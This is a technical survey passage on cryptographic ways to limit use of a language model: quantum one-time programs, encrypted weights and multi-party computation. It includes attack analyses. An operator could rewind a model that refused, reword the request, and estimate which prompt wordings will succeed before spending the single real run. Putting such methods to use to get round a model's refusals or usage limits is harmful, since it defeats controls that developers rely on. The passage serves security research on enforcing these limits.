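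Quantum one-time programs need answers that remain random, so they would not protect a language model with a fixed seed, which is deterministic. Enclaves, however, need a fixed seed to make crashes harmless.

The 2024 work by Gupte and colleagues treats functions of the form f(x; r), in which the user chooses the input x but not the random number r. This is the closest theoretical match to drawing one answer from a language model. For a request of one bit, their construction works as follows:

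1. The developer chooses a secret set of strings, A, and prepares a quantum state that combines all of them. If the strings have 256 bits, A contains 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings.
2. To send a 0, the company measures the state in one way and gets a random string from A. To send a 1, it measures in an incompatible way and gets a random string from a related set.
3. It gives the request and the string to an obfuscated program, which checks that the string belongs to the right set.
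4. The program computes r by hashing the string, and returns f(x; r).

The company can copy the obfuscated program, but it needs a second valid string to get a second answer. Only about one string in 2^128 is valid, so even a quantum computer would need on the order of 2^64 queries to the program to find another. Longer requests can use one state for each bit.

Gunn and Movassagh independently found almost the same construction. With generative AI in mind, they suggest that a developer could sell single uses of a model, which customers would run offline. The quantum state does not grow with the size of the model, and an honest customer only has to store it and measure it in one of two ways. The model runs on an ordinary computer, but inside an obfuscated program, so the overhead of obfuscation remains.

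### When is a second sample prevented?

The construction can allow more than one run of the program. Under the definition that Gupte and colleagues use, an operator can undo a run only if it keeps no information about the answer. Once the operator keeps enough information, the program stops answering other requests.

This is useful only if the answers are random enough. The standard measure is min-entropy, τ, defined so that the most likely answer has probability 2^(−τ). In Gunn and Movassagh's proof, an attacker who queries the program q times gains an advantage of at most about q³ × 2^(−τ). For a million queries, q³ is about 2^60, so a min-entropy of 100 bits would limit the advantage to about one in a trillion. The min-entropy has to be high for every possible request.

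A model that refuses forbidden requests may not meet this condition. If it gives the same refusal 99.9% of the time, its output has only about 0.0014 bits of min-entropy. An operator with a large enough quantum computer could check only whether the answer is that refusal. If it is, the operator could undo the run with an error of at most about 0.03 and try another wording. Over ten refusals, the errors would add up to at most about 0.3. This application to refusals is an inference from the general results.

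Adding random text to each refusal would not help, because the operator could ignore it. Gupte and colleagues describe a function whose answers are highly random but still unsafe. The function has two secrets, a and k, and the second half of every answer looks random.

| Input | First half of the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | a |
| a | k |
| Anything else | 0 |

The attacker sends 0, reads only the first half of the answer and learns a. That half was certain, so the attacker can undo the run, send a, and learn k. With both secrets, it can compute every other answer. Gunn and Movassagh's proof does not rule this out, because it applies only when the attacker reads the first answer in full.

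A language model's answers could have a similar weakness. A thousand answers to one question may differ in wording but agree on the facts, and an operator that reads only those facts might barely disturb the program.

The proofs also assume that the attacker can only query the obfuscated program, not inspect its code. Gupte and colleagues found that without this assumption, some highly random functions can't have a secure one-time program. The functions they could protect without it were specialised cryptographic ones, such as digital signatures.

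The 2026 paper shows that, under standard assumptions, no single method can give every randomised function the most secure one-time program possible. It also describes an attack on programs that let the user check whether the quantum state has returned to its starting point, as versions of the existing constructions do. From one such program, an attacker can estimate statistics about the answers to many chosen inputs. An operator attacking a language model this way might estimate how likely each of many prompt wordings is to succeed, then use its one real run on the best one.

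These attacks require the operator to run the whole model on a quantum computer, which an honest customer never has to do. *Towards Simple and Useful One-Time Programs in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (Stambler, 2026) relies on a similar difference between what an attack requires and what honest use requires. Stambler builds one-time memories from separate quantum bits and argues that they are secure if the attacker can perform only a limited number of quantum steps in a row, though part of the argument is still a conjecture. Such memories could replace the hardware devices in Goldwasser and colleagues' scheme, even for deterministic programs, but the garbled circuit would be just as large.

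### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer compute on encrypted data and produce an encrypted result that only the holder of the key can read. Researchers have used it to run language models, but mainly to hide a customer's prompt from the server. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the server holds the weights in readable form, so the server's operator could run the model without limit.

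A developer could reverse the arrangement by encrypting the weights and keeping the key. The company could copy the encrypted model and run it as often as it liked, but couldn't read any answer until the developer decrypted it. The developer would count the decryptions on its own server, where the company can't rewind the count. The developer would also need proof that each item it decrypts is a genuine answer, because the company could otherwise submit the encrypted weights and get them back in readable form. This design is inferred, and Fan and colleagues don't consider a server that breaks the rules.

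Encrypted computation is getting faster but is still slow. Fan and colleagues needed 366 seconds to process a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B on one H100 GPU. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to 94.5 seconds for a prompt of the same length, and to 21.6 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs. If every token of the answer also took 21.6 seconds, a 500-token answer would take three hours.

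Shorter inputs don't necessarily solve the problem. *MOAI* (2026) lists the computing time for an input of one piece, averaged over inputs that the system processes together. The listed operations add up to about 24 seconds for each of the model's 32 layers, or 13 minutes in total. Hiding the weights would probably take even more computing time. Most multiplications in Fan and colleagues' system combine encrypted data with readable weights, which would also have to be encrypted.

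Another approach is secure multi-party computation, in which the developer and the company would run the model together without showing each other the weights or the prompt. Fan and colleagues cite one such system for a model with seven billion parameters. The developer could count requests, and the company couldn't rewind the developer's part of the calculation. But they would have to exchange large amounts of data throughout every answer, whereas a remote counter needs only a short message per request.
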